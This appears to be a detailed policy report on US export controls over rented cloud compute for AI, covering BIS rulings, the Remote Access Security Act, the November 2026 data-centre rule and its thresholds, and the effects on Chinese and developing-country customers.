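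Under BIS's guidance, providers did not have to ask a customer's nationality. They were also not the exporter when a foreign customer took its results home, because the customer gained most from moving the data. BIS was writing about data in general, but the same reasoning would seem to cover the weights of a model trained on rented machines.

The company had also asked about computers that BIS let exporters ship abroad on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely. It argued that a cloud moves jobs among many machines, so nobody can tell which customer is using which machine. BIS accepted the argument and waived the condition for such clouds. The argument is much weaker for AI training today, because when a customer reserves thousands of chips for three months, the provider can identify which machines it is using.

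A US provider still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. "Knowledge" here includes being aware that something is highly probable. Sending a customer non-public software or manuals could still be an export, and Treasury sanctions applied separately.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the reasoning to software. A foreign customer that runs a program on an American server without downloading it does not receive an export. DeButts (2014) concluded that BIS's opinions, including one from 2011, showed cloud companies how to serve customers abroad without needing export licences.

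### May 2025: training for customers from embargoed countries

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS updated these opinions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The statement concerns AI training for any party headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It lists activities that may require a licence:

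- shipping advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them for such training
- changing the use or user of chips already in a data centre so that they serve such training
- supporting such training as a US person, for example by providing a service

The customer's headquarters matters wherever the chips are, but a licence is required only if the party involved also knows that the finished model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. INF Tech's rental in Jakarta, for example, would have needed a licence under this statement only if someone in the chain knew of such a use.

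A cautious provider could read the statement more broadly. The condition about weapons and intelligence appears once, above the list, while each item mentions only knowledge that the training is for a party from one of these countries. BIS also warned that foreign companies could be added to the Entity List for training models that "could support" such uses, even if they had broken no rule. A data centre in Jakarta could therefore follow the law and still risk losing access to American chips, which gave it a reason to turn away even Chinese customers whose projects were harmless.

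The statement sets no minimum amount of compute and does not mention running finished models. It also covers every D:5 country, so a university in Somalia or South Sudan would be in the same category as a company in Shanghai.

### January 2026: screening remote users in China

The next measure made some chip sales to China easier. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, it considers applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, if they ship from the United States and the exporter meets a list of conditions. Several conditions concern people who would use the chips remotely:

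- The buyer must have know-your-customer procedures that keep out military users, weapons programmes and companies on certain US restricted lists. The exporter must send BIS a description of these procedures.
- The exporter must list the intended rental customers that are located in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or that have their headquarters or ultimate parent there.
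- A buyer that rents out the chips must not transfer the weights of models trained on them to anyone the licence does not disclose, unless BIS gives permission.
- The buyer must not give prohibited parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

The American exporter is thus accountable to BIS for screening done by a Chinese data centre. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. This estimate can hardly include the time needed to obtain a customer list and screening procedures from a data centre in China.

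The condition on weights could also affect developers from other countries. Suppose the Dhaka start-up from the earlier examples rented H200s from a Chinese cloud because the price was lower. Bangladesh is not a listed country, so the exporter would not have to include the start-up in its customer list. But the ban on transferring weights applies regardless of country and, read literally, would prevent the data centre from handing over the finished model unless the licence named the start-up or BIS agreed. A customer that signed up after the exporter received its licence could complete a 90-day training run and then have to wait for approval to receive its model. The data centre might argue that a customer downloading its own work does not receive a transfer, but the rule leaves this unclear.

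The rule also gave Chinese companies a better chance of getting export licenses for chips to be used at home than for chips to be used abroad. BIS would consider an application to ship H200s to a company in Shanghai on its merits, but it would still presume denial if the same company wanted them for a subsidiary in Malaysia.

### May 2026: subsidiaries abroad

Exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to such subsidiaries since November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement into its worldwide licensing system in January 2025. When BIS stopped enforcing that system four months later, some exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

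The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied on 31 May 2026 that it had not, so sales to these subsidiaries still needed a licence. BIS added that genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had, at least "until further notice".

This guidance applies to buying chips, not renting them. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor needed a licence to buy a server but could still rent an identical one from a Malaysian-owned data centre nearby, so stricter enforcement against buyers made renting more attractive.

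### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind US export controls on civilian technology with military uses, to cover remote access. The 2018 law covers exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, notes that the law does not explicitly mention remote access. Representative Bill Huizenga argued for the change by saying "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" during the House debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

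Supporters disagree about how much power BIS already has. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, wrote that BIS has no authority to require a licence when "bad actors" train models remotely on advanced chips. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues more cautiously that current controls "do not clearly reach" rented compute. The cautious version fits the record better, because BIS had already asserted some control over training in May 2025, and its November 2026 rule requires licences for chips bound for certain data centres because of who will rent them. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, that rule narrows the 2009 position but does not completely overturn it.

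The bill would matter most for chips that never leave the United States. When a company in Shanghai rents machines in Virginia, BIS has no chip export to license. It can act against an American provider that knowingly supports weapons or military-intelligence work, but that control doesn't cover ordinary commercial training. The bill would let BIS require a licence for the rental.

The House and Senate versions of the *Remote Access Security Act* would give BIS very different powers. The House passed its version, H.R. 2683, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced the Senate version, S. 3519, in December 2025.

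| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Any "foreign person" | Governments, companies and people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Services | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) |
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, the US list of controlled technology |
| Risk | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
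| Fault | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent access | No standard in the definition |
| Expiry | None | After 10 years |

### Which customers the bill could reach

The sponsors presented the House bill as a measure against adversaries. Representative Mike Lawler, who introduced it, spoke of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, "among many other bad actors". Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from those four countries, including Hong Kong and Macau, and gave examples of the dangerous uses it covered. The definition and examples match the Senate text but do not appear in the bill the House was debating, which would let BIS regulate remote access by a foreign person from any country.

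Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that the bill would authorise BIS to extend existing controls to remote access. BIS could therefore choose to apply the power only to adversaries, but a future administration could extend a rule from China to Kenya without asking Congress again. The Secretary of Commerce would have to keep two committees informed, including about the effect on the US economy, but would not need their approval.

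Treating renting like buying could also affect developers outside the four countries. Companies in parts of Central Asia and the Middle East need a licence to import advanced chips. If BIS applied the same country rules to renting under the House bill, a start-up there would need a licence to use 16 H100s in Virginia, although no sponsor described its country as an adversary. The Dhaka start-up would be less likely to need one, because Bangladesh has not been among the countries whose companies generally need a licence for these chips. Neither version of the bill has a compute threshold that would exempt small customers, although BIS could add one in its regulations.

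Under the Senate text, BIS could require licences from either start-up only if it had a parent company in one of the four countries. A minority investor from China would not normally make a start-up a "foreign person of concern", since the definition depends on a company's location, headquarters and ultimate parent. The definition is less clear for individuals because it covers anyone "subject to the jurisdiction" of one of the four governments, which might include a Chinese citizen working at a university in Nairobi.

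Even the Senate version could lead providers to screen people it was not meant to control, because a provider would have to find out whether a customer had a Chinese parent company before treating that customer as exempt.

### Fault and harm

The House text defines remote access as access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Negligence is a lower standard than the knowledge required by the May 2025 statement. It means failing to take reasonable care, such as by ignoring a warning that a rented machine contained controlled chips. US export law can already impose civil fines without proof of fault, but the House definition offers some protection to a customer that took reasonable care and still reached a controlled chip, because that would not count as "remote access". The bill says it does not lower the degree of intent needed for a criminal conviction.

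The wording is awkward because it describes the foreign customer's access, while BIS can most easily punish the provider. Other clauses also apply the penalties to providing access. A provider that had never asked who its customers were could not safely assume that a court would consider this reasonable. Under the 2009 opinion, providers did not need to ask, so a negligence standard could reverse their incentives even before BIS wrote detailed screening rules.

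The Senate text leaves out these words, so fault would depend on the rest of export law and on BIS's regulations. It sets a higher standard for harm instead. The House text requires the Secretary to determine only that the use of an item could pose a serious risk. Almost any advanced chip would meet that test, because someone could use it to train a dangerous model. Under the Senate text, the use must have "demonstrated" a serious risk through software, such as by:

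- training a model that makes it much easier to develop or acquire weapons of mass destruction, that automates cyberattacks on many targets, or that evades human control through deception
- giving access to tools made mainly for offensive cyber operations
- conducting surveillance designed mainly to undermine human rights

These are examples, so the Secretary could rely on other harms. The word "demonstrated" may cause more difficulty, because it suggests that the government needs evidence of past harm. An official who expected next year's chips to enable a new kind of weapon might have to wait until someone had used them to develop one. But the assessment concerns the use of an item, not each customer's conduct. Once the Secretary had shown that people had used a type of chip for one of these purposes, BIS could require licences from every Chinese customer for that chip, including hospitals.

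### How much of the cloud to cover

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supports giving BIS this authority. IAPS cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, and calculates that this would increase its advanced AI compute by about 60% in 2026. The calculation implies that China has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s from other sources. Tencent's reported deal for 100,000 chips would account for about a seventh of the rented total if those chips match the H100.

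IAPS considers the Senate text too narrow because it covers only IaaS. A Chinese company could train the same model through platform as a service, in which the provider also supplies and manages the training software. IAPS recommends adding such services, including those that let customers adapt or run AI models. The addition makes sense for a law about compute, since a provider could otherwise avoid the control by installing software before renting out the machines.

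IAPS would otherwise keep the Senate's limits on which items the bill covers. The House text extends to items under US export jurisdiction that are not on the Commerce Control List, which include many ordinary commercial products. It also appears to cover software as a service, meaning finished programs used over the internet. That could let BIS decide who may use American AI models, whether or not the user trains anything. A developer in Dhaka might then need a licence both to rent chips and to use an American model to label its training data.

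The Commerce Department has already tried to restrict access to AI models. According to IAPS, it sent Anthropic a letter saying the company needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on existing controls on military intelligence and referred to sending or taking the models out of the United States. It was unclear whether this covered people who used the models online without receiving the weights, though the 2014 opinion suggests it did not. Anthropic shut off access to the models anyway. IAPS therefore sees some value in a law that covers software services, if Congress uses it to define what BIS may and may not control.

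Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the bill could also seriously disrupt cloud companies' compliance work, which for nearly 20 years has been based on the assumption that supplying computing power is not an export. A provider might have to work out which of its machines contain controlled items, keep some customers off them and apply for licences on behalf of others. This would be fairly easy for reserved blocks of AI chips, but the House text could also cover ordinary cloud services, where it would be much harder because jobs constantly move between machines.

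The Senate bill addresses some of these concerns. Within a year, Commerce would have to publish recommendations for reducing compliance costs, protecting applicants' privacy and speeding up licence decisions, after a public roundtable with industry. The Secretary would also have to tell Congress how planned rules would affect American cloud companies' competitiveness. Neither version requires a study of how the controls would affect customers in developing countries.

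### The bill in the Senate

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged Senate leaders in February to prioritize the bill. The bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee in June, according to Policy Soup's *Remote Access Security Act*. WTF Vote's *Remote Access Security Act* showed no action on the Senate's own version since its referral to the same committee in December 2025.

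Also in June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a more modest measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to Commerce (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). The bill could ease the conflict with the Stored Communications Act that trade associations raised in 2024. Customers would not have to wait for a licence under the bill, but a provider could report them on suspicion alone.

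The Senate had apparently not voted on either version of the Remote Access Security Act by early December 2026. Both versions will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce the bill, and the House would have to vote on it again.

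## The November 2026 rule: data centres that serve customers from arms-embargoed countries

Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide large amounts of compute to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS added the requirement to its export regulations as section 744.24, in the interim final rule that also removed the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

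The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The official documents use the term "super intelligence" because a presidential order substituted it for "artificial intelligence".

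### What triggers a licence

Section 744.24 does not declare renting to be an export. It controls the movement and use of the chips, and requires a licence when all of these conditions are met:

- The item is an advanced AI chip, a server containing one, or related software or technology.
- Someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country.
- That person has "knowledge" that a data centre will use it to provide compute, directly or indirectly, to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau.
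- The compute comes to more than 12 million aggregate TPP.

Knowledge again includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. A server maker that sells 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian operator whose main customer is a Shanghai company therefore cannot escape the rule by not asking who the operator's customers are. Suppose instead that the server maker asks, gets a credible answer and ships the chips, and the operator signs up the Shanghai company a year later. The server maker did not have knowledge at the time of the sale, and the operator would then need the licence.

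The word "indirectly" extends the rule to sales through resellers. An operator that sells all its capacity to a Singaporean reseller still has to consider who the reseller's customers are.

Unlike BIS's May 2025 statement and the AI Diffusion Rule, section 744.24 covers training and running models of any kind, whatever the purpose, and exempts only recommender systems.

Export rules usually exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts. Morrison Foerster explains that suppliers cannot use that exemption here, so the licence requirement still applies when an American chip is built into a foreign server. The section does not apply to chips that stay in the United States.

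### Twelve million TPP

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so it takes about 760 of them to reach the threshold, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

In 90 days at 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. The table shows how long they would need for training runs of different sizes.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^22 | 2 days |
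| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 8 months |
| GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimate | 2 × 10^25 | 2 years |
| Threshold in Biden's 2023 order | 10^26 | 10½ years |

A cluster of this size is therefore far too small to train a frontier model in a useful time, but it is better suited to running one. Assuming two operations per parameter for each token and 20% utilisation, 760 H100s could process roughly a million tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, enough for a commercial chatbot with thousands of simultaneous users.

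The threshold applies regardless of how long the rental lasts. A customer that rents 800 H100s for one day exceeds it, although the day would cost only about $54,000 at the standard price implied by Downing's figures.

It is unclear whether the 12 million TPP threshold applies to each customer separately or to all customers from D:5 countries and Macau combined. BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to compute for "an entity" and in others to compute for "companies". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular, and Morrison Foerster uses the plural. The difference matters a lot for small customers. Sixteen H100s come to about 253,000 TPP, or 2% of the threshold, so a start-up in Phnom Penh renting that many would be well below it. If BIS counts customers together, 48 such start-ups in one data centre would exceed the threshold,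 as would a single one if the data centre already provided 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up compute. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator will probably count all customers from arms-embargoed countries together.

The rule also adds together the compute in "linked data centres", which it defines as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two buildings in Johor that jointly run a customer's jobs would qualify. Common ownership alone does not seem to be enough, but large cloud companies routinely connect their sites, and Morrison Foerster suggests they assess whether BIS might treat several sites as one and consider keeping compute for D:5 and Macau customers separate from other customers' compute.

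### When an existing data centre needs a licence

US export law treats a change in an item's use or user within one foreign country as an "in-country transfer", so a chip can need a new licence even if it never moves. If a data centre imports chips for local customers and later uses them to provide more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must first get a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale. A buyer of second-hand servers, for example, faces the same restriction.

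Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This suggests that BIS would cut off their supply of new chips. Losing that supply would be a serious threat to an operator that needs to replace its hardware every few years, and would also affect its other customers, including those with no connection to China.

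The deadline is tight because operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. US agencies are supposed to resolve or escalate an export licence application within 90 days, so an operator that applied on the first day could still be waiting when the deadline arrives.

BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption for or against approval. That is more lenient than its presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese company in Malaysia may have a better chance of renting 1,000 H100s than of buying them. The company still depends on the data centre's operator to apply and wait for a decision.

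INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta come to about seven times the threshold if they match the B200. If the rental is still running, one of the companies involved must get a licence for it. Tencent's deal with Oracle for 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia comes to about 130 times the threshold if the chips match the H100. Being an American company does not exempt Oracle from section 744.24.

### The exemption for recommender systems

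The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products or posts to show each user. BIS gives those used by online retailers and social media companies as examples, and says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Without the exemption, Chinese companies with customers abroad might have to move their recommendation systems or wait for licences to keep running them. One such company is ByteDance, which owns TikTok and uses Malaysian data centres.

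The exemption depends on what the chips are used for, which an operator normally cannot see directly. Distinguishing a recommender system from a chatbot may be harder than spotting a large training run, because both can run continuously for millions of users. Operators will probably have to rely on customers' declarations and check them against whatever usage data they have.

### Checking every customer's owners

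The licence applies only to compute for companies from D:5 countries and Macau, but an operator has to check all its customers to identify those companies. In its summary of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in these places.

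These checks cover more than the 2024 proposal in two ways. The new duty applies to operators of any nationality that use controlled American chips, while the proposal would have exempted a foreign company renting out its own chips in its own country. BIS's summary of the new rule also refers to "any" ownership, without the proposal's 25% minimum for owners who lack substantial control.

Suppose the Dhaka start-up rents its 16 H100s from a data centre in Johor. The start-up is headquartered in Bangladesh and its two founders own 70% of it, so its compute does not count towards the threshold. To establish this, the operator has to ask who owns the start-up, including who backs the Singaporean investor that holds the other 30%. If the backer were a Chinese fund, the start-up would still not need a licence, because a minority investor is not normally a parent company. The operator might turn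 it away anyway, because one small account is worth little compared with the operator's supply of chips.

A company that exports chips to the Johor data centre has no contract with the start-up, but it needs to know enough about the operator's customers to decide whether the sale requires a licence. Some of the start-up's ownership details could therefore end up with a server maker in California.

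### Which countries are in Group D:5

*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, listed 22 countries in the group in January 2025. The table sorts them by the income groups the World Bank published in mid-2025.

| Income group | Countries |
|---|---|
| Low | Afghanistan, Central African Republic, Democratic Republic of Congo, Eritrea, North Korea, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Syria |
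| Lower-middle | Cambodia, Haiti, Lebanon, Nicaragua, Zimbabwe |
| Upper-middle | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya |
| High | Russia |
| Unclassified | Venezuela |

Macau, which the rule names separately, is a high-income territory. The law firm's list omits Myanmar, a lower-middle-income country that is also under a US arms embargo. The countries covered can change as the United States imposes and lifts embargoes.

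On paper, the rule falls mainly on developing countries, which make up 20 of the 22 countries and include nine of the poorest in the world. It also formally treats a hospital in Kinshasa the same way as a technology company in Shenzhen.

In practice, the rule is aimed almost entirely at China. Renting 760 H100s for 90 days costs about $4.6 million at the standard price, more than nearly any university or start-up in the low-income countries on the list can afford. No developer from a D:5 country other than China appears to have been publicly identified as renting American chips on this scale. Russia is the most likely exception because Sberbank and Yandex both train large language models. But both have their own computers in Russia, and US sanctions already keep most Western providers from serving Sberbank. Sanctions also bar American companies from most business with Cuba, Iran and North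 Korea.

The remaining risk to developers in the poorer countries comes from how operators respond. If all D:5 customers share one threshold, an operator with large Chinese clients would also need a licence to serve a laboratory in Phnom Penh or Harare. It could add the laboratory to its application, but refusing a customer with 16 chips would be easier. Even under the more generous reading, an operator might find it simpler to reject every D:5 customer than to track how much each one uses.

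### Chinese companies' rented compute and the Megaspeed case

China may be renting compute equivalent to 670,000 H100s, according to reports cited by IAPS. That is nearly 900 times the new threshold. The figure covers rentals worldwide and is uncertain because neither customers nor providers have to publish their contracts. There is no comparable total for Southeast Asia, where the best-documented deals are.

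On 23 November, a week after issuing the rule, BIS added Singapore-based Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*.

BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a blog post that quotes the notice, notes that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law.

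The investigation into Megaspeed began in 2024. US officials asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to it the next month, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive. The listing followed about 17 months later. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) mentions reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The US and Singaporean investigations were continuing at the time of the listing, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026).

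The Entity List is much harsher than section 744.24. A listed company needs a licence for every item under US export jurisdiction, in any quantity, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The list also applies to named companies wherever their headquarters are, while section 744.24 depends on where an operator's customers come from. If the Nvidia chips that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix reportedly ran for Alibaba stayed in Malaysia, the rental by itself would generally not have needed a licence before November 2026. That may be why BIS based the listing on the risk of diversion.

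### The security case

BIS argues that advanced models could help hostile governments develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. It already required a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, and it calls the control on rented chips a "logical extension" of that policy. The argument for consistency is strong, because a developer can train the same model on rented chips as on its own. A control that covers only purchases therefore mainly changes who owns the chips.

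The low threshold is harder to justify by training risks alone, since 760 H100s would take a decade to reach 10^26 operations. It makes more sense if the government also wants to limit how widely Chinese companies can run their models, or is concerned about customers that rent from several providers.

According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls expect AI systems to take over much of the work of building their successors. If this gives the leader a lasting advantage, a temporary lead in compute could become permanent, so some supporters of the controls think the next few years are especially important. Supporters add that the United States can risk slowing its own development for safety's sake only if China slows down too.

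Rhodium Group modelled how much more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies under two policies. In one, the Trump administration lets Chinese customers rent compute through large American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces the remote-access controls, stops chip smuggling and withdraws permission to sell H200s to China. The table gives the US total as a multiple of the compute available to Chinese companies.

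| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if China makes few advanced chips | 2030, if China makes many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American clouds | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The strict scenario combines several measures, so the table does not isolate the effect of section 744.24, but IAPS's figures allow a rough estimate. IAPS calculates that rented chips add 60% to China's advanced compute. Rhodium Group puts the American lead in 2027 at sixfold without strict enforcement, and removing the rented chips would raise it to nearly tenfold. Remote access would then account for a large part of the difference between the two scenarios, if IAPS's uncertain estimate is about right and BIS refuses most licences.

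### The critics' case

Critics such as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that tighter controls push China to make its own chips sooner, and that the United States would gain more influence by keeping Chinese companies dependent on American compute. In Rhodium Group's model, if strict enforcement didn't affect Chinese chip production, it would give the United States a larger lead in 2030 than allowing rentals would, however many chips China made. But if enforcement caused China to make many chips rather than few, the lead would be fivefold, the same as if the United States had allowed rentals and China had made few.

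The critics' argument is weaker in the short term. China cannot build enough chip factories by 2027 to replace the compute it would lose, so strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead that year even if the critics are right about 2030. The rule will therefore tend to appeal more to people who expect the decisive advances in AI soon than to those who expect gradual progress, who have more reason to worry about its later effects.

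*AI Export Controls*, an analysis from the American Action Forum, a US think tank, argues that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably hinder adversaries' military and AI development but would also limit innovation in the United States. Cloud companies stand to lose large customers. Oracle's contract with Tencent alone is worth about $1.4 billion a year.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November, the day after the US government released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Rhodium Group thinks fear of retaliation will help keep the Trump administration from committing fully to either policy. Case-by-case review would let BIS approve many licences or very few without amending the rule, so the rule's effect on Chinese companies could vary with relations between the two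 governments.

### Legal doubts about past rentals

The rule also casts doubt on whether some earlier rentals were legal. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past data-centre projects that gave remote access to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. If BIS maintains that these projects already needed licences, operators could face penalties for business they believed was legal.

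BIS could try to build such a case on its older controls, which it describes as covering exports of advanced chips "for" entities with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. If an operator bought thousands of chips to fill a single Chinese customer's order, BIS could argue that the chips were for that customer even though the operator owned them. The argument would be weaker if the operator bought the chips for general use and later rented some to a Chinese company.

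Operators have good grounds to argue that their existing services were legal before the rule. BIS concluded in a 2009 opinion that renting out compute was not an export, and Crowell & Moring still described this as BIS's position in January 2026. The rule also gives existing services 90 days to obtain a licence, which would be odd if they had already been illegal.

These arguments apply only to the period before 19 November 2026, because an agency can change its interpretation for the future. Operators may also struggle to get a court to hear them, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's export-control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions. An operator would mostly have to raise these arguments in its defence after BIS had accused it of a violation.

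## The November 2026 rule: chip licences for five countries that host data centres

The November 2026 rule also requires a licence for advanced AI chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will rent them. Section 744.24, the part of the rule about customers from arms-embargoed countries, does not stop a Malaysian cloud company from serving Malaysian universities, but the company now needs a US licence to buy more of these chips. An American company with a data centre in Malaysia can buy them without a licence as long as the exporter files reports.

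The requirement took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster notes that qualifying shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive without a licence.

### The risk of diversion

The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these countries because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means that a buyer passes chips on to someone who could not legally obtain them, in this case mainly Chinese companies.

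The largest known case supports that concern for Southeast Asia. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of the company's servers to China through front companies in the region, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. At the price Indosat paid for its Blackwell servers in Jakarta, that sum would buy about 57,000 chips. BIS's summary of the rule gives the same reason for all five countries, but the case does not explain why Brazil is on the list.

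A licence requirement lets officials examine a buyer before the chips are shipped, but they seldom visit buyers before granting a licence. In fiscal year 2025, BIS carried out 54 checks before granting licences and 1,786 after shipment, in 73 countries. It handled about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025. Unless BIS inspects far more buyers before granting licences, a smuggler with convincing paperwork could still get a licence.

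BIS could instead have blacklisted individual smugglers by adding them to its Entity List, which would have spared honest buyers in the same country. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, complained in July that BIS had added no companies to the list since October 2025. But smugglers can set up a new company faster than officials can list it.

### Adding countries and punishing governments

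The Secretary of Commerce can extend the licence requirement to other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS's summary lists no criteria for adding a country. Officials can therefore respond quickly if smugglers move from Johor to Manila, for example, but a cloud company planning a data centre in the Philippines cannot be sure whether it will need a licence for its chips.

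BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, and lists possible consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status in the US export-control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies or people involved

Import restrictions could hurt exporters that have nothing to do with AI. The threat is credible because BIS also runs the investigations behind US tariffs on steel, cars and semiconductors.

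The summary does not specify how BIS would distinguish a government that tolerates evasion from one that fails to detect it. A government could look slow to US officials partly because they had not shared what they knew. Singapore's authorities, for example, said on 12 November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from US officials in a 2025 investigation into Megaspeed and other companies (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

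The listing also appears to affect local chip designers. Foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule gives foundries fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for advanced AI chips. A Malaysian or Brazilian start-up that designed its own AI chip to rely less on imports could find it harder to get the chip made.

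### American and local providers in the same city

Suppose a data centre in Johor orders 1,000 H100s, enough to exceed the 12 million TPP threshold in section 744.24. Whether the shipment needs a licence depends on who receives the chips and who will rent them.

| Recipient in Johor | Customers | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company | Malaysian developers | Yes |
| Subsidiary of a Japanese company | Malaysian developers | Yes |
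| Subsidiary of an American company | Malaysian developers | No, if the exporter files reports |
| Subsidiary of an American company | One Chinese company renting all 1,000 | Yes, under section 744.24 |

The text of the rule therefore favours American providers over local ones. It also favours them over providers from US allies, more than the AI Diffusion Rule's country quotas did. The exemption depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Malaysian firm probably could not qualify just by registering a holding company in Delaware.

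The Bureau of Industry and Security has not said that it wants to steer customers to American clouds. In its press release, it expresses support for "the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". Selling chips to Malaysian companies would also serve that goal. A security argument for the exemption is that US authorities can more easily inspect and punish a company based in the United States.

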